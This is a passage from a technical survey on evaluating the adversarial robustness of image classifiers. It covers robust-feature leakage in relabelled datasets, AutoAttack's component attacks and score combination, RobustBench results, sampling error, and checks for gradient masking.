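The variance of $f'$ is 1.01, so the correlation is just under 0.1. With 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the standard error of a correlation near zero is $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx 0.0045$. The correlation is about 22 standard errors from zero, so a learner can easily detect the leaked signal.

A correlation this weak can still produce high test accuracy. A classifier that learns to answer +1 whenever $f'$ is positive is right on only about half of the training images, because the nudge never changes the sign of $f'$. On clean images, however, the sign of $f$ is the class, so the same classifier is right every time, having only had to learn the direction of the correlation. A real network has to handle ten classes and many competing features, so the toy case shows that leakage can matter but not how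 much.

Shifting the labels reverses the effect. With two classes, the shift gives $t=-y$, so $f' = -0.9\,t$. The learner therefore predicts −1 when the feature is positive, which is wrong on every clean image. If a network trained on shifted labels still classifies clean images well, robust features like this one cannot explain its accuracy.

### Measuring the leak

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from the two datasets through robust features alone. He started with a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, $f_i(x)=w_i\cdot x$, as features.

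The next step was to certify them. The definition of a robust feature that Ilyas and colleagues had given covers only two classes, so Goh proposed two versions for ten. In the first, a feature has to remain useful for at least one class after the worst perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25. Because the feature is linear, that perturbation lowers it by exactly $0.25\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2$. If $y_i$ is +1 for images of class $i$ and −1 for all others, the condition is

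$$\mathbb{E}[\,y_i f_i(x)\,] - 0.25\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2 \ge 0 .$$

In the second version, the features must come from a model whose prediction stays the same everywhere within that radius for at least 80% of test images. The ten features met both conditions, and establishing this required no attack.

Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each suspect dataset, using only these ten numbers as input, and tested it on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. The random-label data gave 23.5% accuracy and the shifted-label data gave 6.81%. Guessing would give 10%, with a standard error of 0.3 points on 10,000 test images, so chance doesn't explain either result. The shifted-label score was below 10%, as the toy case predicts, because the classifier had learned to associate the robust features with the wrong class.

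Goh compares the two scores with 88% and 44% for networks trained on all the features. The 88% appears to be a mistake, since it matches the random-label result for Restricted ImageNet, while the CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3%. The correction makes the leak look more serious. That network beat chance by 53.3 points, and the robust linear features can supply 13.5 of them, or about a quarter.

Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since ten linear features are only a small sample of the robust features an image may contain, and a robust deep network could supply better ones. The bound applies to what the robust features make possible. It doesn't show which features the deep network used, because non-robust features may have been enough to classify the same images.

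Goh's certificate also covers a radius of only 0.25, half the perturbation budget of 0.5 used in the datasets. A feature that is robust at 0.25 may not be robust at 0.5, and would then count as non-robust in the original experiment. The shifted-label score suggests that this was not a large problem, because the classifier should have scored above chance if the attack had reversed most of these features.

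The original paper's appendix in effect gives a second estimate. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network. Such a network makes little use of non-robust features, so perturbations computed on it should mainly change robust ones. Training on the new random-label images gave 25.2% accuracy on the clean test set, and training on the shifted-label images gave 5.8%. Both results are poor, as they say, but 25.2% is well above chance and close to what Goh found by a different method. It may also be too low, because test accuracy fell as training went on and they report the final value. They had no validation images with meaningful labels to help them decide when to stop.

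### What the shifted labels control for

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern and say it was one of the main reasons they built the shifted-label dataset. They argue that leakage therefore does not affect their main thesis. Goh largely agrees. He found no leakage in the shifted-label data and considers it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy there.

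A network trained on shifted labels can learn to rely on either robust or non-robust features, which point to different answers on a clean photograph of a cat. In training, the robust features of cats appeared under the label "deer", while their non-robust features appeared under "cat", on images of birds that the attack had altered. Ilyas and colleagues found that their network named the true class for 43.7% of test images, the next class for 16.2%, and some other class for the remaining 40.1%. A network trained on perturbations from the adversarially trained network named the true class for 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%. The first network had therefore relied more on the non-robust features, even though the robust ones were also available.

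For the same reason, 43.7% probably understates how well non-robust features work on their own, since the robust features led the model towards wrong answers, and the 63.3% for random labels probably overstates it.

### Perturbations with nothing to learn

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network but teach a new one nothing about the target class. PGD tends to add features of the target. If it pushes a dog towards "plane", for example, it may make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different random starting points and minimised

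$$L(f,x',t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x',y)\big].$$

The first term makes the attacked network $f$ answer $t$, and the second keeps the other ten answering $y$. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of perturbation. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network named the true class of a clean test image and how often it named the next class:

| Perturbation | Fools attacked network | Fools another network | True class | Next class |
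| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, yet networks trained on the perturbed images scored below chance on the true labels. So a network can confidently misclassify an image that contains nothing that helps to recognise the target class.

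"No features" is too strong a description, though, because the second term of the loss rewards changes that make an image look more like its original class to the ten other networks. The perturbations may therefore add features of that class, including non-robust ones, and the new network would learn to associate them with the next class. This may partly explain the high scores in the last column.

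In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues also stress that networks trained on the shifted-label data generalise better from non-robust features than from robust ones. The rows for ordinary PGD weaken this point. In the ℓ∞ experiment, the network predicted the next class far more often than the true one, which is the opposite result. With ℓ2 perturbations, the true class was ahead by only 6 points, at a budget of 2.5 instead of the original 0.5. Which features a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and its budget.

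Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing bugs will not remove the problem as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also think the poor transfer of the new perturbations supports their view. The original paper trained five network designs on the shifted-label data, and the source network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that reached higher clean accuracy. Nakkiran's dataset fits this trend.

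Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data have no fragile features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. In this example, fitting the wrong labels made the network fragile; it was robust when he stopped training after one epoch.

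### Leakage in later experiments

Leakage is also a concern in later work that uses relabelled adversarial examples to look for non-robust features. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) applied the method to the images that a network meets during adversarial training. The experiment attacked a partly trained network, gave each image the wrong label that the attack had produced, continued with ordinary training, and measured accuracy on clean images. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* concludes that these images contain non-robust features. But the attack had no set target, so it could push each image into whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, which will often be one that looks similar. The new label is then neither random nor shifted by a fixed rule, and the robust features of a cat may well help to predict "dog".

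Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) had more reason to worry about leakage in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, because their accuracies were low. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many different images towards the same class. They built random-label datasets from ImageNet-M10, which sorts 60 ImageNet classes into ten groups, and limited perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255. Networks trained on standard perturbations reached 78.7% accuracy on clean images, and those trained on universal ones reached 26.5%. A leak as large as the one in CIFAR-10 could account for most of that 26.5%.

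They checked this in two ways. With shifted labels, the universal perturbations still gave up to 19.1%, against 10% for guessing. They also adapted Goh's test by taking the internal features of networks already trained on ImageNet-M10 and fitting a linear classifier to them on the suspect data:

| Source of the features | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 36.9% |
| Ordinary network, different starting point | 35.0% |
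| Ordinary network, different design (VGG16) | 26.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.3% |

Park and colleagues argue that leakage cannot explain the whole signal because 22.3% is less than 26.5%. But 22.3% is a lower bound on leakage, and they treat it as an upper bound. Another robust network, or a more flexible classifier on the same features, might have closed the 4-point gap. The 22.3% already accounts for about three quarters of the accuracy above chance. The shifted-label result is better evidence that leakage is not the whole explanation, because the robust features there point to the wrong class and the network still scored almost twice chance.

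Park and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation for the class "bird" on an ordinary network and gradually strengthened it. Ordinary networks predicted "bird" more often as the perturbation grew, while an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength. If the perturbation had consisted mainly of faint robust features, the adversarially trained network should eventually have responded. They conclude that robust features are unlikely to be the main source of the signal, though they do not rule out a contribution.

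### Test images among the training data

Training data can also leak the test set. Many robust classifiers train on extra images, collected elsewhere or produced by a generative model. If some of these are copies of test images, the network has trained on part of the test set. A stronger attack will not expose this, because the network may be robust on the images it has memorised. Its score is then accurate for that test set but overstates its robustness on new images.

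The risk is plausible for CIFAR-10, whose images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that researchers also use for extra training data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding 500,000 images from this collection raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 63.05% at ℓ∞ 8/255. Adding a million images from a diffusion model instead raised it to 60.73%.

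They ruled out the most direct route for the generated images by using only generators trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. For two of the three, they confirmed this with the people who had released the models, and they trained the third themselves. They also took 10,000 images from each source and found the nearest neighbour of each one, using a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's features. The neighbour could be a training image, a test image or another image from the same source:

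| Source | Training set | Test set | Same source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% |
| Diffusion model (DDPM) | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% |
| BigGAN | 11.53% | 10.51% | 77.96% |
| VDVAE | 6.71% | 5.76% | 87.53% |
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another, so its images stay close to the training set. The neighbours of real CIFAR-10 images split almost evenly between training and test images, which implies that the two sets were about the same size. An excess of test neighbours would therefore be suspicious, but no source has one. Images from all three generators have slightly more neighbours in the training set, by a little over two standard errors each, as expected of models trained on it.

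Rebuffi and colleagues designed this comparison to measure how varied the extra images were, but it detects copies poorly. It records which set is nearer but not the distance. If 100 of the 500,000 external images were copies of test images, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two of them. A proper check would search all the added images for the closest match to every test image, then inspect the closest pairs.

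Copies of test images in the external data are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Even if the network withstood every attack on a copied image, about 1,900 of the 10,000 test images would need copies to raise robust accuracy from 54.44% to 63.05%. But copies of 200 test images could add as much as 0.9 points, enough to change the order of two closely matched methods.

Testing on newly collected images avoids the problem, as long as the new images are not in the training data either. Ilyas and colleagues tested the networks trained on their relabelled datasets this way, using CIFAR-10.1, a later test set collected to resemble the original. The shifted-label network scored 44%, about the same as on the original test set, and the random-label network scored 55%, down from 63.3%.

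## Which attacks should be run together, and how are their results combined?

A second attack improves a test only if it can succeed where the first one failed. On most of the networks trained on robust datasets, increasing a cross-entropy gradient attack from 20 steps to 100 found few additional adversarial examples, while an attack with a different loss fooled them on almost every image. A tester therefore needs attacks with different weaknesses, and a rule for combining their results into one score.

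### Attacks that fail for different reasons

An attack can fail because of its loss, its gradients or its starting point, so the attacks in a suite should differ in all three. One attack can also compute its perturbations on another model, which avoids using the defended model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one attack that needs only the model's scores and one that needs only the final label, such as the Boundary Attack. A label-only attack needs many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block it by accident. Gradient-free attacks can also fail, and in 2019 the most common reason was that the model was randomised.

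Running several attacks that share the same weakness adds little to a test. The iterative version of FGSM is nearly identical to PGD apart from PGD's random first step, so Carlini and colleagues advise running only one of the two, along with a different kind of attack. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was the strongest one known, because the network may have adapted to it.

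Researchers still combine similar attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many measures, tests robustness with FGSM and PGD. Two of its training setups improved robustness under these attacks but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's components to be different from one another and fixed their settings in advance, so that nobody has to tune them for each defence.

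| Component | What it looks for | What it uses | Effort per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APGD, cross-entropy | A high loss within the budget | Gradient of the loss | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted | A chosen wrong class within the budget | Gradient of a ratio of logits | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | The nearest point where a chosen class wins | Gradients of the logits | 9 runs of 100 steps |
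| Square | A better score for the attacker after random changes | Output scores only | 5,000 queries |

APGD addresses the choice of step size. With a fixed step, PGD's loss stops rising after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and extremely small steps don't give better results either. APGD starts with a step of $\eta = 2\varepsilon$ and adds some momentum from the previous step:

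$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k))\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big).$$

In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size η if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if η did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving η, it returns to the best point found so far. The early steps therefore explore the whole perturbation budget, and the later ones search near the best point.

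Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. For PGD they report the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy, which had momentum and a step of ε/4. These are the average accuracies:

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Difference between two logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

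The loss made more difference than the step size. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered the average by at least 4 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 1 or 2. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect these models' gradients are so unhelpful that taking such large steps amounts to an informed random search.

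### The difference-of-logits ratio

The loss in the last row of the table, DLR for short, corrects the scaling problem of cross-entropy. Let $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}\ge\dots$ be the logits in decreasing order, and let $o$ be the wrong class with the highest logit. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_o - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when another class overtakes the true one. Suppose a defender replaces every logit $z_i$ with $\alpha z_i + \beta$, where α is positive. The order of the classes stays the same, β cancels in each difference, and α cancels in the ratio:

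$$\frac{(\alpha z_o+\beta) - (\alpha z_y+\beta)}{(\alpha z_{(1)}+\beta) - (\alpha z_{(3)}+\beta)} = \frac{\alpha\,(z_o - z_y)}{\alpha\,(z_{(1)} - z_{(3)})} = \mathrm{DLR}(x,y).$$

For example, if four classes have logits 30, 12, 6 and 0, and the first class is the true one, the DLR loss is −18/24 = −0.75. Dividing all the logits by ten leaves the DLR loss at −1.8/2.4 = −0.75 but raises the cross-entropy loss from $1.5\times10^{-8}$ to 0.27. At the original logits, the cross-entropy loss is so small that the true-class part of its gradient rounds to zero in single precision.

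The plain difference between two logits also avoids the softmax, but it scales with α, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause problems. On individual models, the difference loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. DLR's denominator also affects the direction of the attack. For a given gap between the two highest logits, the loss is higher when the third logit is low, so the attack concentrates on one other class.

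The targeted version aims at a class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})} .$$

The denominator must change because $t$ may be the third-ranked class. The original denominator would then be the same size as the numerator for any correctly classified image, so the loss would stay at −1 with zero gradient. The targeted loss needs at least four classes, so it doesn't work for a two-class problem such as reading ballot marks.

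AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD gave a lower accuracy than untargeted APGD in 35 of 36 cases. One network's accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted attack five times, but the four extra runs are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points.

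### FAB and Square

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. If the logits were linear in the image, the boundary between the true class and $t$ would lie at an ℓ∞ distance of

$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\rVert_1}.$$

FAB moves towards this estimated boundary and repeats the estimate from the new point. Rescaling the logits leaves the estimate unchanged because α cancels here too. The attack succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is within the budget. FAB works badly against randomised models because it returns points very close to the boundary, where a small change in the model's output can restore the right answer.

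Square changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favour. It doesn't estimate gradients, so it can work despite the steps and jumps that stop the other three attacks. It is usually weaker than those attacks when the gradients are reliable. But Square gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

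Their results on five CIFAR-10 networks show why they kept all four attacks:

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
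| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

The k-winners-take-all defence makes the network's output jump as the image changes, and FAB found no adversarial examples against it. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the attacks. Across the 49 models without random components, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model. FAB gave the lowest individual score on only five of the 49.

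### One score from several attacks

Croce and Hein count an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Let $s_a(i)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The combined score for $n$ images is

$$R = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a s_a(i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_a(i).$$

The right-hand side is the lowest score from any single attack. Take ten images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, attack B breaks 3 to 6, and attack C breaks only 7. The separate scores are 60%, 60% and 90%. Only images 8, 9 and 10 survive every attack, so the combined score is 30%.

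Attack C lowers the combined score from 40% to 30%, even though the model scores 90% against C alone, because C fools the model on an image where A and B both fail. Averaging the three scores would instead give 70%, and adding a weak attack like C could raise that average, making the model look more robust.

The combined score can't be worked out from the separate scores. If B had broken the same four images as A, and C had broken one of those four, the three separate scores would not have changed, but the combined score would have been 60%. If the attacks had not overlapped, it would have been 10%. Testers therefore have to keep the result for each image. They also have to say which images they counted. If the test set included two more images that the model misclassified without any attack, counting them would lower its robust accuracy to 3 out of 12, or 25%.

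Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of reporting even though the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result. Combining the attacks lowered the score by only 0.24 points for the adversarially trained network in the last row of the table, but by 2.17 points for bilateral adversarial training. Reporting the combined result also prevents unhelpful comparisons in which each of two defences does better against a different attack.

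Randomised defences need a modified rule for combining results. Suppose a network misclassifies an image 2% of the time whatever the attacker does. If the tester makes 100 attempts and counts any error as a success, the image has an 87% chance of counting as broken. Croce and Hein instead classify the same perturbed images five times, choose the attack that succeeds most often for each image, and report average accuracy. Against these models, APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and Square keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes.

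### The re-evaluation of 2020

When they introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein applied it to 58 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 scored lower than their designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. All nine randomised models also scored lower, seven of them by more than 10 points. The largest drops, counting one network per paper, were:

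| Defence | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Reported | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernelised manifold mapping | MNIST, 0.3 | 64.25% | 0.00% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Energy-based classifier (JEM-10), randomised | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 34.0% | 1.02% |

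The reported and new figures are not always exactly comparable, because some designers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the energy-based classifier's reported score from tables in the latest version of its paper. These differences are too small to explain drops of 30 points or more. AutoAttack used about as much computation as the original tests did on average, so extra computation does not explain the drops either.

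AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the defenses. Adversarial Interpolation had reported 68.7% on CIFAR-10, the highest figure in the comparison at 8/255. Under AutoAttack it scored 36.45%, lower than the 44.04% scored by the much older adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

### RobustBench and newer suites

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it that way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models on RobustBench's four lists, which cover CIFAR-10 under two norms, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The newest entries on that list were from 2024, so better results may exist that nobody has submitted.

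RobustBench lists AutoAttack's score next to the lowest score from any known attack, and it invites researchers to submit better attacks and evaluations fitted to a particular defence. For 82 of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, the two scores were the same. This is weak evidence that AutoAttack missed little, because many of these models may never have been tested with anything stronger.

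For 11 of the other 16 models, the lower score came from adding MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at one wrong class after another. It lowered the score by at most 0.13 points, and for the strongest network of Rebuffi and colleagues the score fell from 66.58% to 66.56%. Targeted APGD already tries every wrong class on CIFAR-10, so a second attack of this kind finds few additional adversarial examples. MALT, a newer attack, lowered the top CIFAR-100 model's score on RobustBench only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

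The larger corrections came from attacks that differed more from AutoAttack's components. In three cases, researchers had added something to a network that was already robust:

| Addition | Original network | New network, AutoAttack | New network, best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
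| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but each modified network scored below the original under the best known attack. For the neural ODE block, a component that treats the network's layers as a continuous process, the best known attack was AutoAttack plus perturbations transferred from the original network. AutoAttack has no transfer attack, so testers of a modified network should also attack the original and try the resulting perturbations on both. APGD succeeded against MeanSparse once it used an approximate gradient, which is one way to adapt an attack to a defence that withstands the standard suite.

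Readers can still use the wrong score. Bunzel calls the MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, although RobustBench ranks it second because of the lower score.

More recently, researchers have tried to choose attacks and divide computation between them systematically. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unequal budgets and unverified code have distorted comparisons between attacks. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close each comes to the best result from the whole pool.

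Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, extend this to suites of attacks. They use attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful perturbation. If attack $a$ needs a perturbation of size $d_a(x)$ on image $x$, the suite's result for that image is

$$d(x) = \min_a d_a(x),$$

and the image counts as robust at a budget ε if $d(x) > \varepsilon$. A single run therefore gives the combined score at every budget. To build the suite, their algorithm repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack improves the result most for its cost. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 passes through the network out of a possible 1,000, because further passes rarely find a smaller perturbation.

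Scionis and colleagues tested suites with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image on 13 defences that they had not used to build the suites. The smallest suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences for ℓ2 perturbations, but no suite did so on more than ten for ℓ∞. They compared the area under the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, so a suite that beats AutoAttack may not give a lower accuracy at 8/255. Their reference point is the best result from their own pool of attacks, so a suite can match it and still miss adversarial examples that no attack in the pool can find. Attacks like those in the pool usually follow gradients, so the new suites may lack the protection that Square gives AutoAttack.

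### Steps, restarts and sample size

An image that survives all of AutoAttack takes at least 8,800 passes through the network: about 200 for the first component, 1,800 for targeted APGD, at least 1,800 for FAB, and 5,000 for Square. Scionis and colleagues give a maximum of 7,566. This is presumably an average over images, since AutoAttack's later attacks can skip images that an earlier one has broken.

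Some testers run a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB, which it found posed no threat to its models, and uses fewer attack steps. Its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's. It argues that comparisons remain fair because it runs the same attacks on every model, but that holds only if the missing steps would have lowered each model's score equally. The scores should not appear in a table with full AutoAttack results, where half a point can change the ranking.

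Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling an attack's number of steps to see whether it finds more adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, gradient attacks with a step size of 1/255 generally converge in under 100 or under 1,000 steps, while attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. Doubling is informative only if the step size is sensible, because PGD with a badly chosen fixed step size can stop improving early. Doubling the number of steps then changes nothing, even though changing the step size would. APGD partly avoids this problem because it spreads its step-size checks over however many steps it has.

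Restarts help when success depends on where the search begins. If a single run has a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example, ten independent runs have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the loss or gradient makes success impossible from every starting point, restarts don't help.

Returns from extra computation can diminish quickly, as they did for the one model whose reported score AutoAttack failed to lower. Its designers had measured 52.81% accuracy using 180 restarts of 200 steps, or about 72,000 passes per image. AutoAttack measured 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000, with roughly an eighth of the computation. For k-winners-take-all, more computation made a large difference. AutoAttack's single run of Square left 20.44% accuracy, but ten runs of 10,000 queries each left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The gradient attacks had worked poorly on this network,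 so the result depended heavily on how long Square ran.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack scores because the suite includes Square. The k-winners-take-all result weakens this argument, since Square with its standard budget left the model more than twice as accurate as the longer search did.

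Testing fewer images saves computation but adds sampling error. If the true accuracy under the attack is $p$, the standard error of the accuracy measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 percentage points for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1.6 for 1,000 images, the number Croce and Hein used on ImageNet.

A tester can compare two models more precisely by using the same images for both. If the models differ on $m$ of the $n$ images and are equally robust overall, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{m}/n$. If they differ on 60 of 1,000 images, this is 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 points if each model had its own sample. When computation is limited, it's usually better to run a strong attack on fewer images than a weak attack on all of them, because the tester can calculate the sampling error but not how many adversarial examples the weak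 attack missed.

### Several attacks or several kinds of perturbation?

All four components of AutoAttack search within the same norm and budget. Together they give a better estimate of robustness to one kind of perturbation, but they do not test whether the model resists other kinds. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 each allow changes that the other forbids. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change one colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 can add up to an ℓ2 distance of more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

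Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do not cover perturbations that change only a few pixels. They also found that rankings depend on the size of the perturbation budget, with 17 defences moving at least five places under ℓ2 when they varied it on CIFAR-10. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* uses four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 for this reason, although only larger budgets would show what happens beyond the usual limit.

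If a defence is claimed to be generally robust, Carlini and colleagues suggest also testing it with rotations, shifts, random noise and common types of image damage, without training the model on them. If the claim covers only ℓ∞ robustness, a successful rotation is worth reporting but does not refute it. In the example with ten images, suppose A and B are ℓ∞ attacks and C rotates the image. The model's ℓ∞ score is 40%, and its score against an attacker who may use either an ℓ∞ perturbation or a rotation is 30%.

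## Which signs show that a robustness score is false?

Running several attacks can lower a robustness score, but it doesn't show whether a stronger attack would lower it further. Even without a stronger attack, a tester can look for results that would be impossible if the attack worked properly. These checks test the attack, so a failed check means that the score is unreliable, but the defence may still have some robustness.

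### Accuracy above the clean score

The easiest check is to compare accuracy under attack with clean accuracy, since the tester already has both numbers. A working attack cannot raise accuracy above the clean score, so a higher score under attack shows that the attack is not working properly. Gomes trained one network on FGSM examples at ε = 16/255. It scored 71.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at both budgets. Label leaking can raise accuracy above the clean score, and so can any attack that corrects the model's mistakes.

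A robustness score can exceed clean accuracy only if the tester also attacks the images that the model already gets wrong, rather than counting them as errors from the start. A false score can also be lower than clean accuracy. Another of Gomes's networks, which had gone through catastrophic overfitting, scored 78.0% on clean images and 73.0% under FGSM, but 0.0% under PGD.

### Five comparisons between attacks

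Athalye and colleagues list five further signs of masked gradients. Most follow from the principle that an attacker with more steps, more information or a larger budget should not do worse. The comparisons below are roughly in order of how much computation they require.

An iterative attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck at a point where small steps no longer raise the loss. This comparison can expose a faulty iterative attack, but it doesn't catch a false one-step score. Gomes therefore also treats it as a warning when the iterative attack succeeds far more often, as with the network whose score fell from 73.0% under FGSM to 0.0% under PGD.

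An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues note that at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 (pixels run from 0 to 1), the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, can be at most 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Gomes removed the limit from PGD and found that Adversarial Interpolation kept 4.0% accuracy. Every other network fell to 0.0%, including five that Gomes had identified as masking their gradients, so this check would have detected only one of the six.

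Accuracy should also fall substantially as the budget grows. The size of the fall is more informative than its direction. When Gomes doubled the PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of adversarial training with unlabelled images fell from 59.0% to 33.0%, but that of Feature Scattering fell only from 67.5% to 61.5%, and that of Adversarial Interpolation from 73.5% to 70.0%.

White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. This comparison takes more computation, since Gomes's SPSA attack used 256 random samples and 15 iterations, whereas PGD needed one gradient at each of 25 steps. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image and closely examining any image that only the black-box attack breaks. Average scores can mislead when the sample is small. A network that Gomes trained on PGD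 examples at 16/255 scored 38.0% under PGD and 36.0% under SPSA, but that gap is well within the sampling error if SPSA was tested on only about 100 images, as its whole-percentage scores suggest.

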